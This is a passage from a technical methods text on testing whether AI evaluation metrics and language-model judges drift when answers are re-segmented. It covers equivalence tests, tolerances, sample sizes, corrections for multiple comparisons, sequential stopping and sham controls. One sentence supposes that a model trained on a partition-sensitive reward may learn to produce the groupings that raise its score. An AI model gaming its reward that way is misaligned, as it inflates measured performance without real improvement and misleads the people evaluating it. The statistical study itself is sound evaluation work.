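The standard method for this is two one-sided tests (TOST), which Schuirmann described in 1987 for drug trials. A company that wants to sell a cheaper version of a drug has to show that it works as well as the original, and failing to find a difference is not enough. The null hypothesis in TOST is therefore that the difference is at least as large as the tolerance, and the company has to reject it to show that the drugs are equivalent.

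For a mean drift D̄ with standard error SE and a tolerance T, the tester calculates

t_L = (D̄ + T)/SE and t_U = (D̄ − T)/SE

The first test checks whether the drift is above −T, and the second checks whether it is below +T. Both must be significant at the 5% level. With four runs of each version, the standard error is 0.58. The second test passes easily, with t_U = −3.5/0.58 = −6.0, but the first fails, with t_L = 0.5/0.58 = 0.86 and a p-value of 0.20.

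Checking whether the whole 90% interval lies between −T and +T gives the same verdict as the two tests. The level is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% on its own side. The true drift can't be both below −T and above +T, so the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence is still at most 5%.

Kim and colleagues applied this procedure to a change similar to re-segmentation. Ten professional translators scored machine translations sentence by sentence or paragraph by paragraph, with the whole document in view. Some documents came from one system, while others combined segments from several systems and so lacked consistency. The average scores were 86.1 for the coherent documents and 86.9 for the mixed ones, and the test showed equivalence within 3 points (p < 0.001). In a separate study, readers who saw both kinds of passage picked the coherent one as the work of a single translator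 in 87.3% of trials, so the texts differed noticeably even though their scores were equivalent.

The 90% interval is wider when it is computed from few independent values. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) tests equivalence within 5 percentage points using three run-level means per condition. With three pairs, the standard error is multiplied by 2.92 instead of the 1.645 used for large samples. The paper also acknowledges a problem with its margin, which equals its threshold for a meaningful effect. Equivalence within 5 points can't exclude an effect of 4.9, which would matter almost as much as one of 5, so the tolerance should be the largest drift that would not matter.

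### Beyond, within or undecided

Comparing the intervals with the tolerance gives one of three verdicts:

- **Beyond tolerance:** the whole 95% interval lies below −T or above +T.
- **Within tolerance:** the whole 90% interval lies between −T and +T.
- **Undecided:** neither condition holds.

The first verdict uses the 95% interval so that, at a tolerance of zero, it becomes the ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level. Only this verdict justifies calling a metric partition-sensitive, and only for the re-segmentations tested. If each answer has several variants, the level also needs a correction for the number of tests.

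Whether the drift differs from zero is a separate question, since, as Lakens notes, an effect can be both statistically different from zero and equivalent. The first two rows of the table are the running example, and the others show what different results would mean. All intervals use the normal approximation.

| Mean drift and design | 95% interval | 90% interval | Differs from zero? | Verdict (tolerance 2) |
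|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5, 100 answers, one run | −3.3 to +0.3 | −3.0 to 0.0 | No | Undecided |
| −1.5, 100 answers, four runs | −2.6 to −0.4 | −2.5 to −0.5 | Yes | Undecided |
| −1.5, 370 answers, four runs | −2.1 to −0.9 | −2.0 to −1.0 | Yes | Within, narrowly |
| −0.4, 100 answers, four runs | −1.5 to +0.7 | −1.4 to +0.6 | No | Within |
| −3.5, 100 answers, four runs | −4.6 to −2.4 | −4.5 to −2.5 | Yes | Beyond |

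Four runs of each version are enough to show that re-segmentation lowers the average score, but not whether the drop exceeds 2 points. Reporting only "significant drift" would suggest a fault that the data have not established, while stressing that the 1.5-point drop is smaller than 2 points would ignore the margin of error.

### How many answers would settle it

The estimate of −1.5 is half a point inside the tolerance, so the 90% interval has to extend less than half a point to either side. With four runs of each version, the differences have a variance of 34, so we need 1.645 × √(34/n) < 0.5, where n is the number of answers. This gives an n of about 370.

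That figure assumes the estimate stays at −1.5. Even if the true drift is −1.5, a new estimate will fall on the wrong side of that value about half the time, so 370 answers give only an even chance of the verdict "within tolerance". For an 80% chance, the tester needs about 840 answers.

If there is no drift at all, far fewer answers will do. Lakens gives a formula for this case, which for paired differences becomes

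n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × variance of the differences / T²

The 1.282 is the 90th percentile of the standard normal distribution. We use the 90th percentile because the test can fail at either end of the tolerance range, which splits the 20% risk of failure into 10% at each end. With a variance of 34 and a tolerance of 2, n is about 73. If the true drift is not zero, the calculation has to start from the distance between that drift and the tolerance.

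| True mean drift | Correct verdict | Answers needed, one run | Answers needed, four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Within | 190 | 73 |
| −1 | Within | 540 | 210 |
| −1.5 | Within | 2,180 | 840 |
| −2.5 | Beyond | 2,760 | 1,070 |
| −3 | Beyond | 690 | 270 |

Each figure is the number of answers needed for an 80% chance of the correct verdict. This number grows with the inverse square of the distance between the drift and the tolerance, so a drift close to 2 in size takes a very large number of answers to classify. A drift of exactly 2 will stay undecided however many answers the tester scores, apart from an occasional wrong verdict. Single runs of more answers again need fewer scorings in total than repeated runs of fewer answers (380 against 584 in the first row).

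If the true drift had been zero, the existing design of 100 answers with four runs would have shown equivalence about 93% of the time, so its failure to do so hints that some drift is present. The tester can collect more answers, but she should decide on the new total first. If she adds ten at a time and stops as soon as the interval fits inside the tolerance, the repeated checks make her more likely to find equivalence by chance.

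### Are tolerances arbitrary?

Choosing a tolerance of 2 rather than 1 or 3 is a judgment that someone who dislikes the verdict can always question. Leaving out the tolerance doesn't avoid that judgment, because an ordinary significance test in effect sets the tolerance to zero, and with enough data almost any evaluator would fail it.

If the tester chooses the tolerance after seeing the result, she can pick one that gives the verdict she wants. Given a 90% interval of −2.5 to −0.5, she could declare the evaluator sound with a tolerance of 3 or partition-sensitive with a tolerance of 0.3. Writing down the tolerance and the reason for it before scoring anything prevents this. According to Lakens, guidelines for randomised medical trials also expect researchers to specify equivalence bounds in advance.

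She should also write the tolerance in points rather than SDs. A tolerance of 0.3 SDs of the differences would be 2.8 points with single runs and 1.7 with four, so it would change with the number of runs. Lakens recommends raw units when such shifts are undesirable.

When no decision suggests a tolerance, Lakens proposes using the smallest effect that the available sample could reliably rule out. In the running example, this would be 2.7 points for single runs and 1.7 for four runs (at 80% power). This approach makes the limits of a small study explicit but, like noise-derived limits, it gives smaller studies a looser tolerance. Fixed defaults avoid this problem but are no more closely tied to a decision. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) suggests 0.01 for responses between 0 and 1, or one point on a 100-point scale. If there were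 no drift and each version were run four times, the tester would need about 290 answers to meet that standard.

Readers who need a different tolerance can still use the results if the tester reports the smallest tolerance that the data support. This is the end of the 90% interval farther from zero, which is 2.46 for the four-run design. Anyone who can accept a drift of 2.5 points may treat the evaluator as stable. By the 95% interval, the drift exceeds any tolerance below 0.36. For tolerances between 0.36 and 2.46, the data are inconclusive.

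In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, giving both versions of a judge the same facts changed the gap between their scores by 0.06 SDs, and the data ruled out changes of 0.143 SDs or more. The paper reports limits like this for its null results. It calls them "exclusion bounds" and does not claim equivalence, because the limits came from the data and nobody had chosen them beforehand.

A related option is to report verdicts for several tolerances. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) fixed its margin at 5 percentage points and also reported results for a strict margin of 3 and a lenient one of 7. This helps most when a verdict is close. In the study of audio models, the 90% interval ran from 0.002 to 0.229, which just fitted inside the margin of 0.25, but a margin of 0.20 would have left the result undecided.

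### Scores near the top of the scale

An answer scoring 98 out of 100 can rise by only 2 points, and an answer whose claims are all supported stays at 100% precision when those claims are split. If 60 of the hundred answers were fully supported, a mean drift of −1.5 across all hundred would mean an average drift of −3.75 for the other 40. The overall mean could then be within tolerance when the mean for the imperfect answers is not, so the tester should also report the drift for the answers whose scores could change.

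The same change in points can also matter more in some parts of the scale than in others. A change from 50 to 52 is small by most standards, but one from 96 to 98 halves the share of unsupported claims. A fixed tolerance in points works if readers compare average scores, but if they compare error rates, the tolerance should be relative, such as a change of no more than 10% of the original rate.

Noise often shrinks near the end of a scale as well, because the scores have less room to vary. A single noise-derived limit would then be too wide for the best answers and too narrow for those in the middle. To check whether noise varies with the score in data with two measurements per subject, *Statistics Notes*, a column for medical researchers, suggests plotting the size of each difference against the subject's mean and looking for a pattern.

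### Tolerances for changed verdicts

A limit on the raw flip rate counts noise as drift. In Yorke's study, 21.2% of outcomes changed between identical runs, so a 10% limit would have failed a judge that hadn't changed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* includes a 10% threshold for disagreement at the selection boundary, which it says was set by convention after much of the data existed. Elsewhere, the paper does separate drift from noise. For three pairs of open-weight judges, it found that changing versions added 12, 35 and 14 points to the turnover between runs of the same version.

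The tolerance should apply to either the change in the pass rate or the excess disagreement, depending on the decision. If only the total number of passes matters, the tester can use TOST on the change in the pass rate, as she would for a mean score. The standard error of that change is about √(F/n) when the pass rate hardly changes, where F is the flip rate between single runs of the two versions.

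Showing equivalence takes more answers with pass/fail verdicts than with numerical scores, so it is better to test the scores if they are available. For example, if the pass mark equals the average score, a tolerance of 5 percentage points in the pass rate corresponds to 2 points of drift in the score. About 18% of verdicts would then differ between the two versions, mostly because of noise. If there were no drift, showing equivalence with 80% power would take about 630 answers using verdicts, compared with 190 using scores.

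Where each verdict matters, the tester should use the excess disagreement, but it is easy to set its tolerance too high. Even an excess of one percentage point could mean that one answer in a hundred switched from a certain pass to a certain fail, or that every answer's chance of passing changed by 10 percentage points. The tester should therefore decide how large a change in each answer's chance of passing she can accept, and square it to get the tolerance. For example, a change of 20 percentage points gives a tolerance of 4 percentage points (0.2² = 0.04).

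Only the upper limit needs a test here, because the true excess can't be negative. In Yorke's results, the label-only setup has an excess of 28.2 points, clearly beyond a tolerance of 4. The accuracy-first setup also exceeds that tolerance, but only just, because its 95% interval starts at 4.4. Adding a task description gave an excess of 3.8 with an interval from 1.8 to 6.0, so the result is undecided at a tolerance of 4 but would be within a tolerance of 6.

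## How many variants are needed

In the running example, each of the hundred answers has one variant. Whether that is enough depends on what the tester wants to claim. To estimate the average drift over many partitions, she should run many variants once each. To show that some partition moves the score, she needs repeated runs. To show that very few partitions move it, she needs a large random sample and a precise result for each variant in it.

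### Choosing the set to sample from

All of these statements are about a set of possible partitions, which is usually huge. If an answer consists of n small pieces in a fixed order, each of the n − 1 gaps between them either is a boundary or isn't, so there are 2^(n−1) ways to group the pieces. The nine claims in the finer version of the Curie answer allow 256 groupings, and an answer with 20 pieces allows 524,288. Nine pieces can also be arranged in 362,880 orders, although many would change the meaning, for instance by putting "she" before the name it refers to.

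Tossing a coin for each gap gives every grouping the same chance, but the resulting sample is rarely useful. With 20 pieces, the average is 10.5 units, and only about one draw in 2,700 has 18 units or more. If real dividers leave almost every piece separate, you learn little from such a sample about the groupings that occur in practice.

Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem with computer code in *A Jagged Frontier*, which tests whether AI agents that repair software still succeed when the surrounding code is rewritten without changing what it does. For each variant, their sampler picks three of 14 kinds of rewriting, such as renaming variables or swapping the two branches of a condition, and then picks files and places at random. For each kind of rewriting, it also draws a new probability of including each file, so the variants range from one local edit to changes throughout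 the program. For text, a tester could first draw the share of boundaries to change and then the boundaries themselves.

Because the sampler never uses the agents' results to choose the next variant, Mahmud and colleagues treat the damage they measured as a lower bound on what a deliberate search could do. They also checked each kind of rewriting against about 43,000 existing software tests. Text has no such tests, so someone has to read at least some of the variants to check that the meaning hasn't changed.

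Splits, merges and reorderings are best sampled separately. Splitting a supported claim in the Curie answer raised precision by 5.6 points, while merging two supported claims lowered it by 3.3. The average drift in a sample that combines splits and merges would depend on the proportion of each, and could be near zero.

### Average drift: one run for each new variant

With one variant per answer, the drift SD of 4 in the running example could reflect differences in sensitivity between answers, differences between partitions of the same answer, or both. Suppose for simplicity that it comes entirely from the partitions. The expected scores of one answer's variants then have an SD of 4, and each run adds noise with an SD of 6.

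Mahmud and colleagues derive the variance of the average score over N random variants and R runs in total:

Var(average) = σ_variant²/N + σ_noise²/R

As with repeats and new answers, running the same variant again reduces only the noise term, while running a new variant reduces both terms. Using one run per variant doesn't bias the average, because each run has the right expected value for its variant.

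The table shows the result for 24 runs on variants of one answer.

| Variants | Runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 | 1.47 |
| 12 | 2 | 1.68 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.04 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.61 |
| 1 | 24 | 4.18 |

These are standard errors for the variants' average. To get the drift, the tester has to subtract the original's average, which is also noisy. If she also runs the original 24 times, the standard error of the drift is 1.91 with 24 variants and 2.38 with six.

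Using equal numbers of each kind of re-segmentation helps a little more. *CyclicJudge* (2026) shows this for panels of judges. Assigning judges in rotation cancels their individual biases, whereas picking a judge at random each time adds those biases to the noise. If splits, merges and reorderings had mean drifts of +3, −3 and 0, these differences would account for 6 of the 16 units of variant variance. Drawing eight variants of each kind would remove those 6 units and lower the standard error from 1.47 to 1.38.

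A small set of partitions also needs a correction, which Feng and colleagues give for benchmark items. When items are sampled without replacement from a fixed set, the variance between items shrinks by the fraction of the set sampled. The correction hardly matters for 24 of the 256 Curie groupings. Running all 256 once would remove the variant term and leave a standard error of 0.38 from noise.

For a mean over many answers, one random variant per answer is enough as long as more answers can be added, because each new answer also adds a new variant. Once no more answers are available, scoring new variants is better than repeating runs of the same one. With 100 answers, four runs of the original and four of one variant gave a standard error of 0.58. Replacing the four variant runs with one run of each of four variants would lower it to 0.47, if all the variation in drift comes from the partitions.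 Repeats are worthwhile only if writing and checking a variant takes much more work than scoring it.

The disadvantage is that single runs don't show how much of the variation is noise. In the example, scores from single runs of different variants would have a variance of 52, but you couldn't tell from the data that 16 comes from the partitions and 36 from noise. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which models scores from a panel of judges, uses three runs of each combination for this reason. Estimating the average drift doesn't require separating the two sources, but making claims about particular variants does.

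### Clear averages and unclear cases

Mahmud and colleagues followed their own advice in a study of 54 repair tasks from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. They ran each agent 20 times on the original code and once on each of 20 variants. They paired four models with two scaffolds (the software through which a model reads files and runs commands) to make eight agents. Each agent's results on each benchmark count as one configuration, for a total of 16.

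The success rate fell in 13 configurations, and in six of them the 95% interval for the drop excluded zero. Chance alone would produce about one such interval among 16. The largest average drop was 6.7 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.5 with the simpler scaffold on SWE-bench Pro. These intervals cover only variation between runs on the chosen tasks, so they don't show how the agents would do on other tasks.

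Results for single tasks were much less clear. Only 14 of the 432 combinations of task and agent had an interval that excluded zero, and some of those were improvements. If nothing had changed, a 5% error rate would produce about 22 by chance. Mahmud and colleagues used intervals that are wide for tasks an agent almost always solves (±16 points even if it solves every run), so a count below 22 is not surprising. Because chance alone could produce 14, the list is not good evidence about any particular task.

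If an agent solves a task 80% of the time, the difference in success rate between two sets of 20 runs has a standard error of 12.6 points. Averaging over 26 tasks reduces this to about 2.5 points. Mahmud and colleagues estimate that a single task could reveal only changes of roughly 25 points or more.

Success rates fell in 144 combinations and rose in 79. Noise alone should split the changes about evenly, so this imbalance supports the average result. Three tasks accounted for about two thirds of the 6.7-point average drop. A tester who finds a small mean drift should check whether a few answers produce most of it, and rerun those answers before reporting them as the source.

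### Rules that all answers share

Testers often write a few rules, such as "split every sentence at *and*" or "merge each pair of neighbouring sentences", and apply each rule to all the answers instead of drawing a new partition for each answer. Each rule has its own mean drift, so scoring more answers only makes the drift estimates for those few rules more precise.

Suppose that, in addition to the variation already in the running example, the mean drifts of different rules have an SD of 1.5 points. If K rules are applied to n different answers in total, with one run of each version, then

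Var(mean drift over rules) = 1.5²/K + 88/n

| Rules | Answers in total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 30,000 | 0.87 |
| 12 | 300 | 0.69 |
| 30 | 300 | 0.61 |
| 300 | 300 | 0.55 |

With three rules, collecting a hundred times as many answers barely improves the estimate, while increasing the number of rules to 12 with the same 300 answers reduces the standard error by a third.

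Psychologists have known this problem since at least 1973, when Herbert Clark criticised studies of language that tested many people on a few words and then drew conclusions about words in general. Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014), in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments*, note that the usual power calculations still assume that the stimuli contribute no random variation. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) give the example of an experiment on how people respond to faces from two ethnic groups. Its conclusions should hold for other faces as well as for other people. Here the answers correspond to the people and the rules to the faces.

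Language-model judges show the same effect. In Messing's simulations, studies used one judge and one prompt to estimate the average result over three judges and five prompts. With 100 comparisons, the 95% intervals contained the true average about as often as they should. With 2,000, they contained it only 78% of the time, because the extra data narrowed the interval around the result for one judge and prompt.

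Repeated runs under one partitioning rule can't show whether an evaluator depends on that rule, so several rules are needed. Zhu (2026) makes a similar point about prompt wording in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, noting that agreement between repeated samples at one prompt measures only the randomness of the model's output. Testing whether a judge depends on the wording therefore requires different wordings.

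One variant is enough if the claim is about a single divider. A team that plans to replace its current divider with a specific new one can test that change alone. It should report only that the new divider changes the score, and make no claim about re-segmentation in general.

### Does any partition move the score?

A tester may care less about the average than about whether some partition changes the score. The range, which is the highest score among the variants minus the lowest, is the obvious statistic for this, but it grows with the number of variants even if none of them drifts. The table gives the range that noise with an SD of 6 would produce if each variant is run once.

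| Variants | Average range | Range that noise exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.8 | 16.6 |
| 4 | 12.4 | 21.8 |
| 10 | 18.5 | 26.8 |
| 20 | 22.4 | 30.1 |

If ten variants differ only by noise, the average range of their scores is 3.08 noise SDs, or 18.5 points. If their expected scores also differ, with an SD of 4 points, the average range rises only to 22.2 points. So a 20-point range across ten partitions is almost no evidence that the partitions matter.

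Picking the best of many noisy scores has the same effect on leaderboards. If a developer submits K versions of a model and publishes only the best result, the expected gain is the noise SD times the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. Messing estimated this gain for 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes. If one judge with one prompt replaced the voters, the gain would be 56 points on the leaderboard's Elo scale. Averaging over three judges and five prompts would reduce it to 32 points.

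Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested ten small language models on five benchmarks, using four versions of the prompt and 500 examples per version. The difference between the best and worst accuracy over the four versions ranged from 0.8 to 91.6 percentage points.

The largest of these ranges are far too big to be noise, but the smallest may be only noise. All the runs used the same random seed, so they don't show how much the results would change on a rerun. If 10% of the verdicts (correct or incorrect) changed on a rerun, each accuracy would have a noise SD of about 1 point, and noise alone would produce an average range of about 2 points over four prompts. Two of the reported ranges, 0.8 and 1.4 points, are smaller than that.

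Karmakar and Chatterjee give 95% intervals for some of the ranges, such as 5.0 to 12.0 points around a range of 8.4. These are useful for comparing models, but an interval that excludes zero is not evidence of sensitivity. A range can't be negative, so resampling the examples will usually give an interval above zero even if the prompts are equally good.

#### Testing all the variants together

The tester can show that some partition matters, without identifying which, by checking whether the variants' averages differ by more than the noise within each variant would explain. This is an ordinary analysis of variance, and it requires repeated runs of the same variant. Suppose she has 40 runs for variants of one answer, and the variants' expected scores have an SD of 4. At the 5% level, the test would detect the differences about 40% of the time with 20 variants run twice each, 62% with ten variants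 run four times each, and 68% with five variants run eight times each. She can't do the test with 40 variants run once each, although that design is best for estimating the average.

#### Testing each variant

Identifying which partition moves the score requires a separate comparison for each variant. If ten variants have no drift and the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 40%. For 20 variants it is 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each of ten variants needs a p-value of 0.005 or less. A permutation test can't produce a p-value that low with five runs of each version. Holm's method gives the same protection and is slightly less strict. The smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/10, the next at most 0.05/9, and so on until one fails.

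With the correction, the number of runs needed grows much more slowly than the number of variants. Detecting a 6-point drift in a single variant 80% of the time takes about 16 runs of each version without a correction, 27 with a correction for ten variants, and 38 with a correction for a hundred.

All the variants of an answer are compared with the same original, so if the original happens to score low, every variant will seem to raise the score. The Bonferroni and Holm corrections remain valid, but the original should get more runs than each variant. The best ratio of original runs to runs per variant is about the square root of the number of variants, or roughly three to one for ten variants.

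Even a large change may not be significant after a Bonferroni correction. One of the largest changes in the study of code agents was a 55-point improvement on a single task. With 20 runs on each side, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of at least 0.00015 for a difference of that size, but correcting for all 432 comparisons would require a p-value of 0.00012 or lower.

#### Confirming on fresh runs

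The most extreme score among the variants is usually due partly to luck. With ten variants, no drift and one run of each, the highest score is on average 9.2 points above the expected value. The tester should therefore use the first runs only to choose a variant, then score it and the original again and estimate the drift from the new runs alone. If she chose only one variant, she doesn't need to correct the new comparison for the ones she discarded.

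The claim determines what must be new. New runs are enough for a claim about one partition of one answer. To claim that a rule moves scores in general, she also needs new answers. If the original result came from a small set of rules, she should draw new rules as well. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* similarly recommends that replications of psychology experiments use new stimuli, and often more of them, in case the first result depended on peculiarities of the original set.

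### Do most partitions leave the score alone?

Testing a random sample of partitions can put an upper bound on the share that drift beyond the tolerance, but only testing all of them can show that none do. If that share is p, the chance that N random variants include none of them is (1 − p)^N. With 29 variants and p = 10%, that chance is just under 5%. So if none of the 29 exceeds the tolerance, the tester can say with 95% confidence that at least 90% of partitions stay within it.

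| Share of partitions within tolerance (95% confidence) | Variants needed if none exceeds it | Variants needed if one exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 |

The tester has to choose the number of variants before drawing any. If she draws 59, finds one beyond the tolerance and then adds 34 more, the last column no longer gives 95% confidence, because she would have stopped at 59 after a clean result.

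The bound applies only to variants drawn at random from the set she described, so 59 variants written by hand don't support it. Even 299 clean results leave room for exceptions, since 1% of the groupings of a 20-piece answer is more than 5,000. These exceptions may not matter for a benchmark report, but they could matter for a training reward, because the model may learn to produce the groupings that raise its score.

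The table also assumes that the tester knows whether each variant's drift exceeds the tolerance. If the evaluator has no randomness, she can find out from one run of each version. With a noise SD of 6, a variant with no drift will differ from the original by more than 2 points in 81% of single comparisons, so she will almost never see 29 results in a row within the tolerance.

Noise can also hide real drift. If her method catches only a share s of the variants that are beyond the tolerance, she has to divide her upper limit on the proportion of such variants by s. If the method catches 80% of them, fifty-nine clean results support the claim that at least 94% of variants are within the tolerance. If it catches half, that figure falls to 90%.

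An equivalence test controls this second error, because it passes a variant beyond the tolerance at most 5% of the time. Fifty-nine passes then support a figure just under 95%, but they can be hard to get. Suppose 59 rules are each tested on 100 answers, with four runs of each version. A rule with no drift passes about 93% of the time, so if the results are independent, all 59 will pass only about 1% of the time. With 200 answers per rule, all 59 will pass about 92% of the time.

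For one answer, the same approach would take thousands of runs. It is more practical to estimate the mean and SD of the drift and use them to calculate the share beyond the tolerance. If the drifts of an answer's partitions are normally distributed with a mean of −1.5 and an SD of 4, about 64% of them exceed a 2-point tolerance in one direction or the other, even though the average drift is within it. This result depends on the assumption of normality, particularly if the claim is about rare partitions.

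### Estimating all the drifts together

A hierarchical model estimates the average drift, the variation between partitions and the noise together, and uses them to adjust the estimate for each variant. The adjustment moves each observed difference from the average towards zero by the factor

σ_variant² / (σ_variant² + σ_noise²/K)

where K is the number of runs of that variant. In the running example this is 16/52, or 0.31, for one run and 0.64 for four. Among ten variants run once each, the highest will be about 11.1 points above the average. The model's estimate for it would be only 3.4 points above, which is the right figure on average if the drifts and the noise are normal.

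This reduces the exaggeration that comes from picking the most extreme variant, but it doesn't replace new runs. The factor is an estimate, and a poor one when there are few rules. The formula used earlier for noise gives the SD of the rules' mean drifts a relative error of about 50% with three rules and 24% with ten, even if thousands of runs have determined the noise SD almost exactly.

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, use a related model to decide which verdicts of a panel of judges need human review. For each item, the judges choose between two answers, and the model describes the log-odds of their choice as

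aⱼqᵢ + bⱼ + δ_c + κⱼ_c + error

Here qᵢ is the panel's shared preference on item i, aⱼ is how strongly judge j follows it, and bⱼ is that judge's general leaning. The effect of a changed condition, such as swapping the answers or using a stricter rubric, has a part common to all judges, δ_c, and a part specific to each judge, κⱼ_c. The fitting procedure shrinks both parts towards zero, but shrinks the judge-specific part more.

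To study re-segmentation, a tester could make each partitioning rule a condition, but she would have to add an interaction term between answer and rule. Without that term, each rule in the model would shift a judge's log-odds by the same amount for every answer. Verdict probabilities would still change more for answers near the boundary between verdicts, but the model couldn't represent a rule that raises some answers' scores and lowers others'.

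She would also need repeated judgments. On two of their five benchmarks, Ba and colleagues collected new judgments from five judges under six conditions, with one judgment at temperature zero for each combination. The error term therefore mixes rescoring noise with any real differences in how items respond to a condition. That may be acceptable for ranking items by risk, as Ba and colleagues do, but measuring drift requires separating the two.

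### Stopping early

Checking results as they come in and stopping once they seem clear inflates the error rate of an ordinary test. If a tester runs a 5% test after every 20 answers, up to 100, and stops at the first significant result, she will find drift about 14% of the time when there is none. With ten checks, the figure is 19%. Confidence intervals have the same weakness. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an ordinary interval has its stated coverage only at a sample size chosen in advance.

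If the checks can be planned in advance, the simplest solution is to use a stricter threshold at each one. For five equally spaced checks, requiring a mean drift of 2.41 standard errors instead of 1.96 keeps the total error rate at 5%.

Other methods allow a check after every answer. *CELEUS* (2026) uses an e-process, a running measure of evidence that doesn't grow on average if the null hypothesis is true. The test rejects the null hypothesis when the e-process reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% level. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the test ever rejects it is at most 5%.

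A simple version for re-segmentation works like a series of bets. If the partition makes no difference, the variant is as likely to score below the original as above it. The tester starts with a value of 1 and, for each new answer, multiplies it by 1.13 if the variant scores lower and by 0.87 if it scores higher (a tie changes nothing). In the running example, a true mean drift of −1.5 would make the variant score lower in about 56% of pairs, and the value would typically reach 20 after about 370 answers. This version only detects a drop. To detect a rise as well, the tester can run a second series with the multipliers swapped and require either series to reach 40.

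The bets have to be on independent results. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests how well models read financial charts, handles related pairs by betting on the average of each group instead of on every pair. A tester with five answers to each prompt should place one bet per prompt, on the average of the five.

She can also stop when the interval is narrow enough, whatever the estimate. This is safer than waiting for significance because, when scores are roughly normal, the width of the interval depends on the spread of the differences and not on their mean. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends a Bayesian version of this approach and argues that its conclusions remain valid under any stopping rule. That applies to the probabilities the analysis assigns to different drifts. If a tester stops as soon as the interval excludes zero, her false alarm rate may still exceed 5%. The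 method requires that items come in random order and that the model doesn't change during the evaluation.

### When to call a metric partition-sensitive

The following rule applies to claims about a metric's average score:

1. Before scoring, write down which outputs the claim covers, which splits, merges and reorderings are allowed, the tolerance, the number of answers and variants, and any planned early checks.
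2. For each kind of re-segmentation, draw a random variant of every answer and estimate the mean drift from the paired differences. If a few shared rules produce the variants, include the variation between rules in the standard error or limit the claim to those rules.
3. Call the metric partition-sensitive for that kind if the whole interval lies beyond the tolerance. When testing all three kinds, use 98.3% intervals (2.39 standard errors on each side) instead of 95%, since any one of them could lead to the verdict.
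4. If a search through many variants or rules suggested the claim, apply step 3 to fresh runs only.
5. Call the metric stable on average only if the 90% interval for every kind lies within the tolerance. This needs no correction, because all of them have to pass.
6. In all other cases, report that the result is undecided.

Claiming that few partitions move the score also requires the random sample of 29, 59 or 299 variants, because large drifts in opposite directions can cancel out and leave a small average.

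In the running example, the mean drift of −1.5 is undecided, so the tester can't call the metric partition-sensitive. Suppose she then tests each kind separately on 100 answers, with four runs of each version, and finds mean drifts of −3.5 for splits, −0.4 for merges and −1.5 for reorderings. The corrected interval for splits runs from −4.9 to −2.1, entirely beyond the 2-point tolerance. She can report that the metric is partition-sensitive for splits at this tolerance, that merges stay within it on average, and that reorderings need more data.

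## Showing that the unit boundaries caused the change

In the running example, splitting units lowered the mean score by 3.5 points, more than rescoring noise can explain. But splitting an answer usually changes more than the unit boundaries. The splitting tool, often a language model, may drop a qualifier, replace a pronoun with a name or add line breaks, and any of these could have lowered the score. To attribute the drop to the boundaries, the tester needs controls that keep everything else the same.

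### Same tool, original boundaries

The simplest control is a sham transformation. The tester runs each answer through the splitting tool but sets it to return the original units. If the tool corrects spelling or changes punctuation, the sham version will contain those changes too. Any score difference between the sham and the original that exceeds the noise comes from the tool, not from new boundaries.

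If the tool returns the original text unchanged, scoring the sham is the same as scoring the original again. Comparing the two texts first can therefore avoid unnecessary runs.

A clean sham doesn't prove that the splits changed only the unit boundaries. A language model told to leave the units alone may simply copy them, but to split a sentence it has to write new subjects and verbs.

### Splitting and joining again

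For a stricter control, the tester splits the answer and then puts the pieces back into the original units. This round trip is stricter because the tool does all the rewriting that a split requires.

It is better to rejoin the four pieces of the Curie claim by placing them end to end without rewriting them, because if she asks the tool to turn them back into one fluent sentence, it may restore whatever the split removed. The rejoined version has the wording and length of the split version but the boundaries of the original. Comparing it with the original shows the effect of the new wording, and comparing it with the split version shows the effect of the boundaries.

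The table continues the running example with invented results for the two controls.

| Version | Wording | Boundaries | Mean change from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sham | Tool's copy of the original | Original | +0.1 |
| Rejoined | Same as split version | Original | +0.2 |
| Split | New | New | −3.5 |

The boundaries therefore account for −3.7 points. With 100 answers, four runs of each version and the same SD of drift as before, the corrected interval is −5.1 to −2.3. The whole interval is still beyond the tolerance of 2, so the verdict for splits stands. If the rejoined version had scored 1.5 points below the original, the boundaries would account for only −2.0 points, with an interval of −3.4 to −0.6, and the verdict would change to undecided.

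The extra version costs 400 scorings, which the tester should interleave with the others.

Round trips are less useful for the other two kinds of re-segmentation. If she merges units by plain joining, the words don't change, so there is no rewording to control for. If she reorders units, restoring the old order gives back the original text, so the round trip only tests the software. Reordering can still break references, and she has to check the content to find the broken ones.

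### Checking that the content is the same

Some splits lose information that joining restores. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) splits a sentence stating that Albert Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and received a Nobel Prize in 1921. The second piece begins with "He", so a judge that sees it alone can't tell who won the prize. The rejoined version would score well and the split version badly, and the tester would attribute the difference to the boundaries when the missing name caused it.

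Their main check for lost content measures the share of the original's names, dates and numbers that appear in at least one piece. The Einstein split scores 1.0 because his name is in the first piece. A second check, on whether each piece makes sense alone, catches the pronoun, and a repair step replaces it with his name.

A tester who repairs a piece should rejoin the repaired pieces, so that both versions contain the added name, and then repeat the checks. Tran and colleagues warn that a language model correcting its own split can introduce new compound claims while fixing old ones, and they allow it only one attempt per sentence.

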